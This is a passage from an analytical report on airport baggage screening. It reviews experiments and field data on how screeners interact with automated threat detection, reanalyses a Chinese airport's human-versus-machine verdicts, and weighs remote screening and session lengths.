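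The 2020 experiment by Hügli and colleagues also suggests that screeners can find easier items on their own. With the part-time aid, they must have found about three-quarters or more of the easier explosives that had no frame. But that aid was off for most bags, so screeners had little reason to take a missing frame as a sign that a bag was safe.

These experiments suggest that human review of unmarked bags works well for items that screeners recognise easily and poorly for others. How much it adds at an airport therefore depends on which items the software misses. If those are mostly items that people also find hard to recognise, the lower catch rates in these experiments are a better guide to what human review would add.

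### When the frame is in the wrong place

The 2025 experiment was designed mainly to study miscues, which are alarms that mark the wrong place while a prohibited item lies elsewhere in the image. A miscue is in one sense a machine miss, because the software hasn't found the item, but the screener still sees a frame around the wrong place.

Each of the three groups had 32 incorrect alarms, but they were distributed differently. In one group, all 32 were on harmless bags. In another, all 32 were miscues, 16 on images of guns and 16 on images of knives. The third group had 16 false alarms on harmless bags and 16 miscues, split equally between guns and knives. The frames were meant to mark explosives, so the researchers were testing whether a mistaken explosives alarm makes people miss a different kind of weapon.

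Screeners in both groups with miscues had a knife detection rate about eight percentage points lower than screeners whose false alarms were all on harmless bags. For guns, only the mixed group did significantly worse.

The eight points are an average over all 32 knives, many of which had no misplaced frame. If the loss came only from images with a misplaced frame, it was about 16 points on those images in the all-miscue group and about 32 points in the mixed group, where only eight knife images had one. The researchers suggest that people in the all-miscue group learned to respond to a suspicious-looking mistake by searching for a weapon elsewhere in the bag, because every incorrect alarm they saw was on a bag that contained one. The mixed group couldn't learn this. The difference between the groups could also be due to chance, since each had only about 33 people.

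Miscues would be less common at an airport than in the experiment. If an explosives detection system has a false alarm rate of 7% and raises false alarms as often on bags with knives as on other bags, it would misplace a frame on about seven in 100 bags with a knife. If screeners' detection rate fell by 16 to 32 percentage points on those seven bags, they would miss about one or two more knives per 100. With a false alarm rate of 20%, they would miss about three to six more. The researchers expect the effect to be stronger at airports because prohibited items are much rarer there.

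With automated decision, this kind of error becomes an advantage, because a bag with a misplaced frame goes to the search table, where an officer may find the knife while looking for an explosive. Huegli and colleagues recommend automated decision partly for that reason. They also want screeners to keep inspecting every image for guns, knives and explosives.

An older experiment found much greater harm. Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005) had students look for knives in greyscale baggage images with an aid that marked possible targets. According to Huegli and colleagues, correct marks helped, especially when the aid was reliable, but students missed most of the knives when the mark was in the wrong place. Professional training and the later study's use of colour images may each explain part of the difference. Colour makes prohibited items stand out more.

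The aids also differed. The students' aid looked for knives, as the students did, so they could take a mark to mean that their search was done. Screeners with an explosives alarm still had to look for guns and knives. If this difference affected the results, miscues from APIDS, which looks for guns and knives, could do more harm than miscues from explosives detection. Neither experiment tested this with professional screeners.

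Marking a location still has advantages over a general warning. In *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance*, Goh (2005) compared a green circle around the suspected item with a green border around the whole image. The circle can cause attentional tunnelling, in which people concentrate on the marked spot and neglect the rest of the image. But participants relied on the aid more appropriately with the circle than with the border, and a more reliable aid produced a clear improvement in performance only when it used the circle.

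When Goh then took the aid away, people who had used it did better than a control group who had never had it, and those who had used the more reliable circle benefited most. Eye tracking showed that people with the circle spent more time looking at the target, which may have helped them learn what it looks like. This is some evidence against the worry that using an aid makes people worse at searching without one, though two sessions can't show the effect of years of use.

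### Students, professionals and what reliance measures

Novices have the most to gain from an aid and might defer to it more. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, tested this with 30 certified screeners and 31 students, one of whom the researchers excluded for poor detection. Participants looked for guns and knives in 265 greyscale images, half of which contained a weapon. Half of each group had an aid that was right 75% of the time. They could choose between a general warning, a frame around the suspected item and no help.

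The aid raised the students' d′ from 1.15 to 1.49. It made almost no difference to the professionals, whose d′ was 2.29 without it and 2.33 with it. The professionals followed the aid more often than the students did, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Their compliance was 76%, compared with 58% for the students, and their reliance was 96%, compared with 88%.

These figures don't show that professionals are more inclined to defer. The aid never missed a weapon, so every image without an alarm was harmless, and reliance measured only how many of those harmless bags people passed. Skilled screeners should pass more of them even if they ignore the aid. Compliance has a similar problem, because most of the images with an alarm did contain a weapon, and people who recognise more weapons will agree with more of these alarms. The compliance and reliance figures also cover only 12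 professionals, because three of the 15 who could use the aid chose to work without it.

The aid in this experiment never missed, so it couldn't cause omission errors. The experiment therefore shows who benefits from correct advice, but not who would catch the machine's misses. Chavaillaz and colleagues list that as a question for later research.

People's ratings of how much they trust an aid don't seem to predict who will miss unmarked items either. Professionals and students in the 2019 experiment gave similar trust ratings. In the 2022 experiment, 59 screeners' answers to a trust questionnaire did not correlate significantly with how often they passed unmarked explosives. An airport that wants to know whether its screeners rely too much on the software would need to test them with items the software misses.

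### How much of the image people search

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) directly measured how much of each image people searched before deciding whether it contained a gun or knife. The researchers showed each image for a fifth of a second, then covered it in grey except for a small window that participants moved with the mouse. A computer recorded how much of the image they uncovered. The researchers analysed data from 45 people, all new to baggage screening.

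For half of the experiment, participants had an aid that labelled each image as dangerous or safe but did not mark where a weapon might be. It was right 85% of the time. In each block of 60 images, half of which contained a weapon, it raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon.

With the aid, participants stopped searching harmless images sooner and uncovered less of them. They always uncovered more of a harmless image than of one with a weapon, where they could stop as soon as they found it. The difference was 22 percentage points without the aid and 18 with it. This effect was modest, but it is the clearest evidence in these experiments that an aid can make people search less.

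Searching less did not lower the hit rate, which works out at about 90% with or without the aid. This is unsurprising, since the aid identified 29 of every 30 images with a weapon. Any harm from searching less would appear in the images where the aid missed the weapon, but each participant saw only two of those, too few to estimate *m*. The aid's false alarms did lead participants to wrongly flag more harmless images, about 17% with the aid compared with 13% without it.

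The researchers also varied the time limit. Participants given ten seconds per image were right 90.4% of the time, and those given five seconds were right 83.7%. Most of the extra errors were missed weapons. The shorter limit did not make people depend more on the aid. Time pressure did have that effect in some earlier studies, but it was much stronger in those studies. Rieger's participants also had little reason to defer to the aid, since they were right 88% of the time without it, more often than the aid itself.

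A busy checkpoint can therefore weaken human review even if screeners don't trust the software any more than usual. They have less time to search, so they miss more items, including those the software missed. The experiment can't show how large this effect would be at a real lane, because looking through a small moving window is slower than looking at a whole image.

### Less searching, misdirected attention or difficult items

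Three explanations for omission errors recur in these experiments. Screeners may search less when they have an aid, look mainly where it points, or be unable to recognise the items it misses.

Misdirected attention can't explain the 60% and 82% miss rates in the 2022 experiment, because those images had no frame to attract it. It could plausibly explain the missed knives in the 2025 experiment, where a frame marked something else. Response times in that experiment were about the same in all three groups, so people with miscues don't seem to have given up sooner. They may have spent time on the framed area that they would otherwise have spent on the rest of the bag.

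Screeners searching less could explain the 2022 results, but two findings count against it. The aid didn't make screeners faster with the easier images. It also didn't affect how many guns and knives they found, although it never marked these weapons. If screeners had been passing bags the aid hadn't marked after only a glance, they should have missed more guns and knives than the unaided group did.

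Rieger's participants did search less, but their aid covered every weapon they were looking for, so a "safe" verdict gave them a reason to stop. Screeners using an explosives detection system still have to search the image for guns and knives. The reassuring result from 2022 may therefore not hold once a checkpoint adds APIDS and the software covers most of what a screener looks for.

People may also check less as the software improves. In interviews after the subway experiment, Zhou found that participants with the 70% aid felt they had to check every "safe" image carefully, while those with the 90% aid were willing to follow its advice. The sample was small, and the interviews didn't measure how carefully participants actually searched.

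Difficulty is the best-supported explanation for most of the misses in 2022. The unaided group also missed many of the explosives, screeners dismissed many that had a frame around them, and other screeners caught most of the machine's misses when the items were easier. Automation bias could still have made a smaller contribution. Screeners might see an odd shape, notice that it has no frame and decide it is probably nothing. If they searched just as thoroughly but required more evidence before flagging an explosive, their search times and their detection of guns and knives would not change.

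Eye tracking could separate some of these possibilities. If a screener's eyes never reach an item, the search was incomplete or went to the wrong place. If the screener looks at the item and still passes the bag, they either didn't recognise it or made the wrong decision about it. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews about fifteen years of eye-tracking research on baggage search.

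According to CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025), the centre recorded where screeners looked and how long they looked at threats, with and without the newer APIDS software. It planned to publish the findings, but no results appear to be public yet. To measure automation bias, such an experiment would also need to show items that the software misses to both aided and unaided screeners. Varying which items go unmarked from one screener to the next would prevent a few unusually hard images from deciding the result.

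### Reducing dependence on the marks

Research on reading mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast cancer screening, offers some ways to make people less dependent on a computer aid. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, a laboratory study, discusses earlier work in which people relied too much on computer marks, especially when the marks appeared with the image. This over-reliance was weaker when the computer acted as a second reader, showing its marks only after the person had made an initial decision.

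An airport could copy this by hiding the frames until the screener has judged the image. A missing frame then couldn't lead the screener to stop searching early, and a misplaced one couldn't distract them. Only bags that the screener had cleared and the software had marked would need a second look, which is at most about one bag in 11 at a false alarm rate of 9%. But screeners would lose the help a correct frame gives during the first search, and they might be reluctant to reverse a decision they had just made.

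*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that telling people about an aid's drawbacks beforehand made them less dependent on it while preserving its benefits. *The message matters* found that changing the aid's recommendation also affects how well people detect rare cancers. An airport could, for example, replace a message that a bag is safe with one that says the software found no explosive.

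Telling screeners how often the software misses explosives may not be enough. In the 2022 experiment, screeners knew that the aid missed a quarter of explosives and had practised with feedback, yet they still missed most of the explosives it didn't mark. If that was mainly because they couldn't recognise them, a warning would make them search harder without telling them what to look for. They would need training on the items their airport's software tends to miss.

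## Human and machine verdicts on the same real bags

An airport can learn which items its software misses, and whether its screeners would notice them, by comparing the two on the same bags. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, did this with 33,819 X-ray images from checkpoints at a Chinese hub airport. More than 100 screeners had judged the bags during 199 hours of ordinary work. The researchers then ran a detection model on the stored images, and a screening expert decided which verdicts on each bag were correct.

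The model is a neural network from the same group. Zhang, Kong and colleagues presented it in *On Using XMC R-CNN Model for Contraband Detection within X-Ray Baggage Security* (2020) as a detector of guns and knives, with hit rates of 96.5% and 95.8%. At the airport, all its alarms were for power banks, cosmetics, liquids, lighters or lithium batteries, so the developers had presumably retrained it.

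### Who was right about which bags

| Case | Expert's verdict | Screener | Machine | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prohibited item | Flagged | Flagged | 7,448 |
| 2 | Prohibited item | Flagged | Cleared | 339 |
| 3 | Harmless | Flagged | Cleared | 745 |
| 4 | Harmless | Cleared | Flagged | 4,473 |
| 5 | Prohibited item | Cleared | Flagged | 840 |
| 6 | Harmless | Flagged | Flagged | 479 |
| 7 | Harmless | Cleared | Cleared | 19,495 |

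Cases 1, 2 and 5 add up to 8,627 images with a prohibited item. Screeners flagged 7,787 of them, a hit rate of 90.3%, and the machine flagged 8,288, or 96.1%.

The machine's extra detections came with many more false alarms. Huang and colleagues give a "false alarm rate" of 13.6% for screeners and 37.4% for the machine, but these figures are the share of flagged images that were harmless. Of the 25,192 harmless bags, screeners flagged 1,224 (4.9%) and the machine flagged 4,952 (19.7%).

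It is hard to say whether the screeners or the machine better distinguished bags with prohibited items from harmless ones. Screeners had a d′ of 2.95 and the machine 2.6, so by that measure the machine found more prohibited items mainly because it alarmed more readily. But if evidence from bags with prohibited items is twice as spread out as evidence from harmless ones, as Sterchi and colleagues found for screeners, d_a is 2.7 for the screeners and 2.8 for the machine.

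### Checking what the machine cleared

Huang and colleagues combined the human and machine verdicts in two ways. In one, which they call "Reject-priority", every machine alarm stands and screeners look only at the images the machine cleared.

The machine cleared 20,579 images. Screeners had flagged 1,084 of them, correctly in 339 cases and needlessly in 745. At the paper's average inspection time of 21.2 seconds per image, checking all the cleared images would take about 121 hours, or 21 minutes for each prohibited item found.

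That is probably too high, because the researchers got 21.2 seconds by dividing the total operating time by the number of images, which may include time spent waiting for bags. At 21.2 seconds per image, a reviewer would check 170 images an hour, a fifth of what the Smiths belt described earlier can carry. *Research and Design of an Intelligent Judgment Mode for Urban Rail Transit* (Xiong, Jin and Zhang, 2024), a planning study for metro security, assumes that a reviewer with software assistance needs two seconds per bag. At that speed, each find would take two minutes.

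The paper also understates the time per bag in its combined arrangements, because it counts an image twice when both the machine and a screener examined it. Its figure of 8.1 seconds per bag for Reject-priority should be 13.0 seconds.

Even so, human review did better here than in the invented example in the section on arithmetic, where a small change to the machine's threshold worked just as well. Review of the cleared images raised the false alarm rate from 19.7% to 22.6%. If the airport had instead lowered the machine's threshold to reach the same rate, with d′ unchanged, the machine would have found only about 70 more items, compared with the screeners' 339.

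The drawback is that this arrangement would flag 42% of all bags for search, compared with 27% when screeners worked alone. A lane that can search only one bag in 20 without extra staff could not use the arrangement with this machine at this setting.

### The reported hit rate of 100%

According to the paper, screeners and the machine together caught every prohibited item under Reject-priority. This follows from the table of outcomes, whose seven cases don't include prohibited items that both cleared.

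At least one item very likely got past both the screeners and the machine. Screeners found 89.9% of the items that the machine flagged. If they had the same chance of finding each item the machine missed, the probability of their finding all 339 would be far below one in a trillion.

A method called capture–recapture gives an estimate of how many items both missed. Ecologists use it to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch carries a mark. Here the machine's detections are the first catch and the screeners' are the second. If their errors are independent, then

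items both missed = 840 × 339 / 7,448 ≈ 38.

That would be one in about 500 of the images that both cleared, and the team's hit rate would be 99.6%.

The estimate is higher if the items that the machine misses also tend to be hard for people. The table shows how the paper's figures would change at different correlations between human and machine misses.

| Correlation of misses | Items both missed | Machine's hit rate | Catch rate on machine misses | Team hit rate |
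|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 95.6% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 0.11 | 117 | 94.8% | 74% | 98.7% |
| 0.3 | 322 | 92.6% | 51% | 96.4% |
| 0.5 | 745 | 88.4% | 31% | 92.1% |

The correlation of 0.11 comes from the harmless bags, where the overlap can be measured. If false alarms had been independent, screeners and the machine would both have flagged about 241 of the same harmless bags, but they both flagged 479. Misses may overlap more or less than false alarms do. Screeners flagged some kinds of prohibited items that the machine did not, which would reduce the overlap in misses.

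The design of the review may explain why the expert found nothing that both the screeners and the model had missed. The paper describes the review as an assessment of decisions that they had already made. If the expert knew that both had cleared an image, there was little reason to study it closely. The expert also worked from the same X-ray images, so an item that nobody could make out would have counted as harmless.

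### Checking only the alarms

The other arrangement, "Clear-priority", is alarm-only viewing. The paper reports a 96.1% hit rate for it, the same as the machine's alone. The two rates could match only if screeners had never dismissed a correct alarm, but they had cleared 840 of the items the machine flagged.

Huang and colleagues count those 840 items as caught. By their own procedure, an image that the machine flags and a screener clears belongs with the cleared bags. Only the 7,448 items that both flagged would have been stopped, so the hit rate is

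7,448 / 8,627 = 86.3%.

This is lower than the hit rate of either the screeners or the machine alone. The table compares all four arrangements, using the expert's verdicts and leaving out any items that both missed.

| Arrangement | Items caught | Hit rate | Harmless bags flagged | False alarm rate | Images people view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners alone | 7,787 | 90.3% | 1,224 | 4.9% | 33,819 |
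| Machine alone | 8,288 | 96.1% | 4,952 | 19.7% | 0 |
| Alarms stand, screeners check cleared images | 8,627 | 100% | 5,697 | 22.6% | 20,579 |
| Screeners check alarms only | 7,448 | 86.3% | 479 | 1.9% | 13,240 |

The correction reverses one of the paper's main conclusions, that both arrangements detect more than screeners alone. Alarm-only viewing would have missed 1,179 items, 40% more than the 840 that screeners missed by themselves. Huang and colleagues recommend alarm-only viewing for express parcels, metros at peak times and railways during holiday travel, partly because they believed it detected as much as the machine.

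If screeners reviewed only the images the machine flags, they would view 61% fewer images than they do now and search fewer than half as many harmless bags. Compared with searching every flagged bag, their review avoids 4,473 needless searches but lets 840 prohibited items through, or about one for every five searches avoided. An airport might accept that trade-off for cosmetics but is unlikely to accept it for weapons.

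Alarm-only viewing also has the highest overall accuracy, with 95.1% of bags classified correctly, compared with 93.9% for screeners alone, 84.4% for the machine and 83.2% for Reject-priority. This order is the reverse of the ranking by hit rate.

### Screeners who never saw an alarm

Huang and colleagues combined the verdicts afterwards. The screeners did not see this model's verdicts while inspecting the bags, so automation bias and the cry-wolf effect could not arise. The study shows how much the judgments of people and software overlapped, but not how screeners would behave if they could see the software's verdicts.

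In the experiments described earlier, screeners who could see the machine's verdict found between 18% and more than 70% of the explosives it missed. At rates of 18% to 70%, screeners at this airport would find 61 to 237 of the 339 items the machine missed, and the team's hit rate would be 96.8% to 98.8%. The lower end is probably too pessimistic, because explosives may be harder to recognise than most of what this airport was looking for.

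Sorting the images would also change how often screeners see a prohibited item. At the checkpoint, 26% of images contained one, but among the images the machine cleared, the known share is 1.6%. People miss more prohibited items when such items are rare, so screeners would probably catch a smaller share of the machine's misses in practice, even if they did not know that a machine had sorted the images.

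For alarm-only viewing, the effect should go the other way. About 63% of the alarmed images contained a prohibited item, so screeners might flag them more readily than they did in the original mixture and dismiss fewer correct alarms. The corrected 86.3% could then be too low. The true figure could not exceed the machine's 96.1%, and it would come close only if screeners confirmed almost every correct alarm.

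### A checkpoint full of power banks

The high share of correct alarms depends on what the airport was looking for. Screeners flagged 9,011 images, 82% of them for power banks and 9% for cosmetics. The 82% includes false alarms, so power banks' share of the real prohibited items may be a little different. Screeners flagged only 144 images for rarer items, including knives, tools, alcohol and mercury.

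None of the machine's 13,240 alarms was for an item in that group, so under alarm-only viewing, screeners would see a knife only by chance. This weakness barely affects the overall hit rate, because software that missed all 144 could still find more than 98% of the prohibited items. Huang and colleagues warn that alarm-only viewing may leave rare items undetected.

But rare items can't account for most of what human review added. Even if all 144 flags were correct and the machine had cleared all of those bags, at least 195 of the 339 finds would have been power banks or other common items that the model was supposed to recognise.

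The time needed for each find also depends on how common prohibited items are. If only 1% of bags had contained one, with the same machine error rates and the same 21.2 seconds per image, each find would have taken about 12 hours, even if screeners had caught everything the machine missed. For items as rare as firearms at American checkpoints, each find would take years of viewing.

The study needs repeating by people with no stake in the software, since one of the researchers, Yong Zhang, helped develop the model. The images are confidential, so outsiders can't easily check the expert's verdicts or have a second expert judge the same bags. The counts in the main table are still useful because they are detailed enough to expose the mistake about alarm-only viewing.

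### Trials at other airports, in the post and on the metro

China has run a larger comparison but has given no error rates for it. ICAO's *Research on and Application of Advanced Technological Means to Reduce the Impact* (2024), a paper that China presented to aviation directors from Asia and the Pacific, describes trials at ten airports that compared software with screeners on cabin bags, checked bags and air cargo. It reports only that the software generally met expectations and sometimes exceeded them. ICAO's *Research on and Application of Advanced Technological Means to Reduce the Impact* (2025), China's paper for the organisation's Assembly, is more cautious and calls the software's detection performance a key barrier to changing how checkpoints work.

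The 2025 paper also lists a use that Huang and colleagues did not consider, in which the software reviews images after a screener has decided. By their counts, the machine would have flagged 5,313 of the 24,808 images that screeners cleared, and 840 of those flags, about one in six, would have been correct. The machine thus had more to add to the screeners' work than they had to add to the machine's, though someone would still have to separate the 840 correct flags from the 4,473 false ones.

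Singapore's Changi Airport has also trialled an AI system but did not publish the numbers. In The Star's *Changi Airport trialling AI to improve security screening for carry-on luggage* (2023), the airport's operator said the system did as well as screeners, or better, at flagging some prohibited items. OpenGov Asia (2024) reported that false alarms were a major challenge and that the system was best suited to assisting screeners. This fits the Chinese data, in which the machine found more than people did but stopped four times as many harmless bags.

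Japan Customs' *AI を活用した X線画像の認識・識別に関する調査研究* evaluates a system that X-rays international mail and recognises types of contents, such as paper, so that a conveyor can separate low-risk parcels from the rest. The customs laboratory developed the system between 2017 and 2020. The laboratory reports that the software recognised more than 90% of the examples of each of 21 types, but doesn't compare it with customs officers on the same parcels.

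For metros, Xiong and colleagues cite a 2022 station trial of railway screening software in which 92% of alarms were accurate and 3.5% of prohibited items went undetected. The miss rate is close to the machine's 3.9% in Huang's study, but there are no screeners' verdicts to compare it with.

On one Guangzhou metro line, Xiong and colleagues found that about 28% of items needed a further check, mostly because they were liquid containers. Staff who opened them found very few that were banned, so a machine with the error rates in Huang's study would raise mostly false alarms there. Xiong and colleagues nevertheless plan for software to take over most of the viewing. For a city network with 200,000 bags in a peak 15 minutes, they calculate that the present system, in which software only assists reviewers, needs 445 reviewers if each bag takes two seconds. Their plan would need 413 at first and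 54 once the software is almost free of errors. At 21.2 seconds per bag, the present system would need about 4,700.

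## Field data on remote screening

The metro staffing figures assume that any reviewer in a city can take the next image from any station. Airports call this arrangement centralised image processing. It lets screeners inspect cabin bags from a room away from the lane, and a few airports have given researchers enough records to compare screening in the room with screening at the lane.

### How an image reaches a screener and the verdict returns

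At a conventional lane, one screener views images from only one scanner. With centralised image processing, the scanners share a network and their images join a common queue. According to the trade-show site International Security Expo, the system sends each image to the first available screener. The screener clears the image or marks the suspicious spot. The decision goes back to the original lane, where the conveyor releases the tray or sends it to the search table.

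Sharing a queue lets an airport use fewer screeners because the lanes are rarely all busy at once. In an invented example, six lanes each produce 450 images an hour, and a screener needs six seconds per image on average. If each screener serves one lane, the standard formula for random arrivals gives an average wait of 18 seconds per image. If all six share one queue, the wait falls to under two seconds. With five screeners, it would be nine seconds, but each would view nine images a minute instead of 7.5, and a heavier workload can lower detection.

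Centralised processing doesn't always mean remote screening. Kuhn (2017), in *Centralized Image Processing at Checkpoint Security*, found three layouts at European airports: screeners sat beside the lanes and shared images, worked in a room close to the checkpoint, or worked in a room further away.

Larger airports have screened hold bags remotely since the beginning of the century, but remote screening of cabin bags was still relatively new when Kuhn reviewed it in *Centralised Image Processing* (2017). In UK government slides from November 2016, Jones noted that five British airports used centralised processing, that no regulation covered it, and that its effect on security was still an open question.

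### The same screeners at the lane and in a quiet room

The first field comparison came eight years later. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed two years of threat image projection (TIP) records from a European airport. The same screeners worked both at the lane and in a remote room, with the same image system and the same flat, multi-view images. The final analysis covers 1,482 screeners and 642,035 projected images, 58% viewed at the lane and 42% in the remote room.

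Screeners found slightly more of the projected items when they worked remotely. For the average screener in the study, the estimated hit rate rose from 86.9% at the lane to 88.1%, which means about 9% fewer misses. The log-odds of a hit rose by 0.104, which multiplies the odds (hits divided by misses) by about 1.11.

With so many images, chance is an unlikely explanation. The paper gives a confidence interval of 0.984 to 0.998 for the odds ratio, which must be a misprint because it excludes the estimate of 1.109. The published standard error gives an interval of about 1.09 to 1.13.

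The cause of the gain is less clear. Latscha and colleagues measured average noise of 65 decibels at the lane and 32 in the remote room, so most people would hear the lane as roughly ten times as loud. Screeners at the lane also have impatient passengers in front of them, and an earlier field study found that screeners hurried when queues were long. But the two workplaces may differ in other ways, such as lighting. The statistical model also did not account for the hour of day or the checkpoint the bags came from. If the remote room got easier bags, that could explain some of the gain.

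### Better detection or a lower threshold?

The longer processing times that the paper's abstract reports for the remote room occurred only when screeners missed an item. They took about 0.6 seconds longer than at the lane before wrongly clearing a bag, but were slightly faster when they correctly detected an item. If they had found more items in the remote room simply by spending longer on each image, their correct detections should have been slower too.

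Latscha and colleagues suggest that screeners in the remote room flag bags more readily. Needless searches may seem to matter less to them because they can't see the passengers being delayed. A screener with a lower threshold for flagging is quicker to flag a bag and slower to clear one, which matches the response times.

False alarm rates would show whether remote screeners are better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones or just flag more bags, but the airport's system didn't provide them. If screeners at the lane flag 5% of harmless bags, and the evidence from bags with prohibited items varies as much as it did in earlier experiments, an increase to about 6% would produce the whole gain in the hit rate without any improvement in telling the bags apart. At 450 bags an hour, that would mean four or five more needless searches per lane each hour. An airport could perhaps get the same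 result by instructing screeners at the lane to flag more readily.

The system also didn't record how long screeners spent on harmless bags, which make up nearly all the work. If those took an extra 0.6 seconds too, a screener who averages seven seconds per image would need about 9% more time.

At Frankfurt, by contrast, screeners concentrate better and get through bags faster in a separate room, according to Sven Blumenschein, quality officer at the training academy of the security company FraSec, in CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 29*. This has sometimes led to congestion in passenger screening. That is one manager's impression, but it is a reason for an airport to time its own screeners before deciding how many it needs.

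### Who is screening matters more than where

Detection rates varied much more between screeners than between the lane and the remote room. By the model's estimates, a screener one standard deviation below average finds about 80% of projected items at the lane, while a screener one standard deviation above average finds about 92%. Moving to the remote room adds about one percentage point. Latscha and colleagues conclude that airports would gain more from selecting and training screeners well.

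The study also can't show whether remote screeners are better at correcting the software, because its analysis doesn't include the machine's verdicts. It doesn't report the share of correct alarms that screeners accept (*c*) or the share of the machine's misses that they find (*m*). If remote work raised the odds of finding a missed item by the same factor of 1.11, an *m* of 25% would become 27%. If the machine found 90% of prohibited items and nobody could dismiss its alarms, the team's hit rate would then rise from 92.5% to 92.7%.

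Remote work could have a larger effect on *c*. If screeners at the lane dismiss alarms partly because passengers are waiting, they might accept more of them in a quiet room, probably including more false ones. No published field study appears to have tested this.

### How long screeners can keep going

European rules limit continuous inspection of cabin baggage images to 20 minutes, after which the screener takes a ten-minute break or moves to another task. Rotation is easy at a lane, where the next position is a few steps away, but it can involve a longer walk from a remote room. If the walk takes three minutes each way, a screener who works for 20 minutes spends almost a quarter of the total time walking. With 35-minute sessions, the share falls to about 15%.

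In the doctoral thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) reports that the limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance. In typical vigilance tasks, people watch a display for simple, rare signals and often begin to miss more of them after 15 to 20 minutes. Screening is more active because screeners search a complicated image and make a decision for every bag.

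Buser's thesis includes a laboratory test of whether the limit suits this work. Seventy-one professional screeners inspected images in two one-hour sessions, three to five weeks apart. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other worked without a break. An eighth of the images contained a threat in one session, and half did in the other.

Detection didn't decline over the hour. Sensitivity, measured by d_a, rose slightly after the first 20 minutes, and breaks had no measurable effect on it. Screeners did change how readily they flagged bags, flagging fewer harmless bags after the first 20 minutes when threats were rarer and more when threats were common. The researchers had told them the share of threats at the start, so they seem to have adjusted more to what they saw than to what they were told.

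The group without breaks reported more distress. A one-hour laboratory session also can't show what happens when people work such sessions several times a day for months, or when threats are much rarer than one in eight.

### Four months at a working checkpoint

The research team then tried longer sessions at an airport checkpoint whose screeners already worked remotely. It randomly divided about 50 screeners into two groups. One group worked sessions of about 20 minutes. Those in the other could continue for up to an hour but were told to stop if they felt tired or could no longer concentrate. After four months, 41 screeners had completed at least eight sessions. Together they worked 2,376 sessions and viewed 436,512 images, according to CASRA.

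People with the longer limit stopped after about 35 minutes on average. The researchers used 1,170 of this group's sessions to see how performance changed during a session. Those sessions contained about 250,000 images, including just over 6,000 projected threats.

Whether the hit rate fell during a session depended on workload. At the average of 8.7 images a minute, it did not decline by a statistically significant amount. At 12 images a minute, screeners found a smaller share of the projected items as the session went on. The thesis prints the coefficient for this effect without its minus sign, but its text and CASRA's newsletter both describe a decline. About 85% of images came at times of low or average workload.

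Detection may have fallen at average workload even though the decline was not statistically significant. If the hit rate was around 88%, the best estimate is a drop of 0.7 percentage points for each standard deviation (probably 10 to 15 minutes) of time spent screening. The margin of error runs from almost no change to a drop of 1.6 points. A drop of that size would cancel the whole benefit that Latscha and colleagues found for remote work.

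Long sessions also look safer because screeners could stop early. Those who lost concentration after 25 minutes could leave, so the results for the 50th minute come mostly from people who still felt able to continue. Screeners who had to stay for 50 minutes might do worse.

Screeners also became slightly faster during a session and sent fewer bags to a search. Buser calls this greater efficiency, which is true if the bags they stopped sending were harmless. But the number of bags sent to a search includes those that screeners were right to reject, so part of the drop could come from missed items.

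Screeners showed no sign of growing more tired over the four months. Their hit rate rose as the study went on, although they also took longer over each image and rejected more bags. Those with the longer limit reported no more distress than the others and felt more engaged, perhaps because they could decide when to stop. Fifteen people answered a survey about session length. Most of their answers centred on about 32 minutes as the best length, and on average they found it difficult to continue after 39 minutes.

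### What this means for the 20-minute limit

CASRA recommends considering sessions of 30 to 40 minutes in remote rooms, with close monitoring of detection. The evidence supports trying sessions of that length if screeners may stop early and the workload is moderate. It gives much less support to a fixed 40-minute session, or to long sessions at the busiest times of day.

Each airport would also have to find out what counts as a moderate workload. Buser describes an earlier field study by Meuter and Lacherez, published in 2016, in which sessions lasted up to 30 minutes. The hit rate fell by two percentage points during a session when screeners viewed more than 5.4 images a minute. In the four-month study, the checkpoint's average was well above that rate, but detection fell clearly only at even higher workloads.

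A quiet room doesn't seem to stop screeners' hit rate from falling during a session. Latscha and colleagues found that it fell at about the same pace in the remote room as at the lane, and faster in both places when screeners had more images per minute. Sessions lasted no more than 25 minutes, so the study didn't test whether the two workplaces would differ in longer ones.

An airport that introduces centralised processing may want to cut staff and lengthen sessions at the same time. With fewer screeners, each would view more images per minute, and long sessions did the most harm at high image rates. The effect of long sessions could be different with alarm-only viewing, since every image would have a mark to judge. Neither study tested how long people can do that well.

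### Gains and losses from leaving the lane

| Change | Possible effect | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Quieter room | Fewer distractions | Noise levels, and a gain of about one point in the hit rate for remote work as a whole |
| No queue in view | Less hurry, and more willingness to flag a bag | Response times that fit this explanation, but no false alarm rates |
| Shared queue of images | Shorter waits or fewer screeners | Nothing in these field studies; the saving above is a calculation |
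| Passenger out of sight | No chance to notice behaviour or ask about an item | Nothing in these field studies |
| Bag out of reach | Search depends on a colleague who didn't inspect the image | Nothing in these field studies |
| Reliance on a network | A slow or broken link can hold up several lanes | Nothing in these field studies |

Losing contact with passengers may matter little in remote screening. A screener beside the lane might learn that an odd shape is a medical device, or notice that its owner is nervous. But a screener who sees a new image every seven seconds has little time to watch anyone, and passengers also distract screeners from the images.

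Passing the bag to a colleague looks like a more serious weakness. The officer at the search table has to open the right bag and understand what the mark on the image refers to. If the officer looks in the wrong pocket, a correct decision in the remote room doesn't stop the item. Threat image projection (TIP) can't reveal this failure because there is no real item in the bag to find. A covert test with a real object covers the whole process from scan to search, so an airport would learn more about this risk by comparing covert test results from remote and local lanes than by using TIP.

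A network fault is easier to notice than a missed item, since the bags stop moving. It can harm detection indirectly, because trays pile up when images arrive late and screeners may then hurry through the backlog. An airport can limit the problem by keeping workstations at the lanes, which centralised systems allow.

### Review from another country

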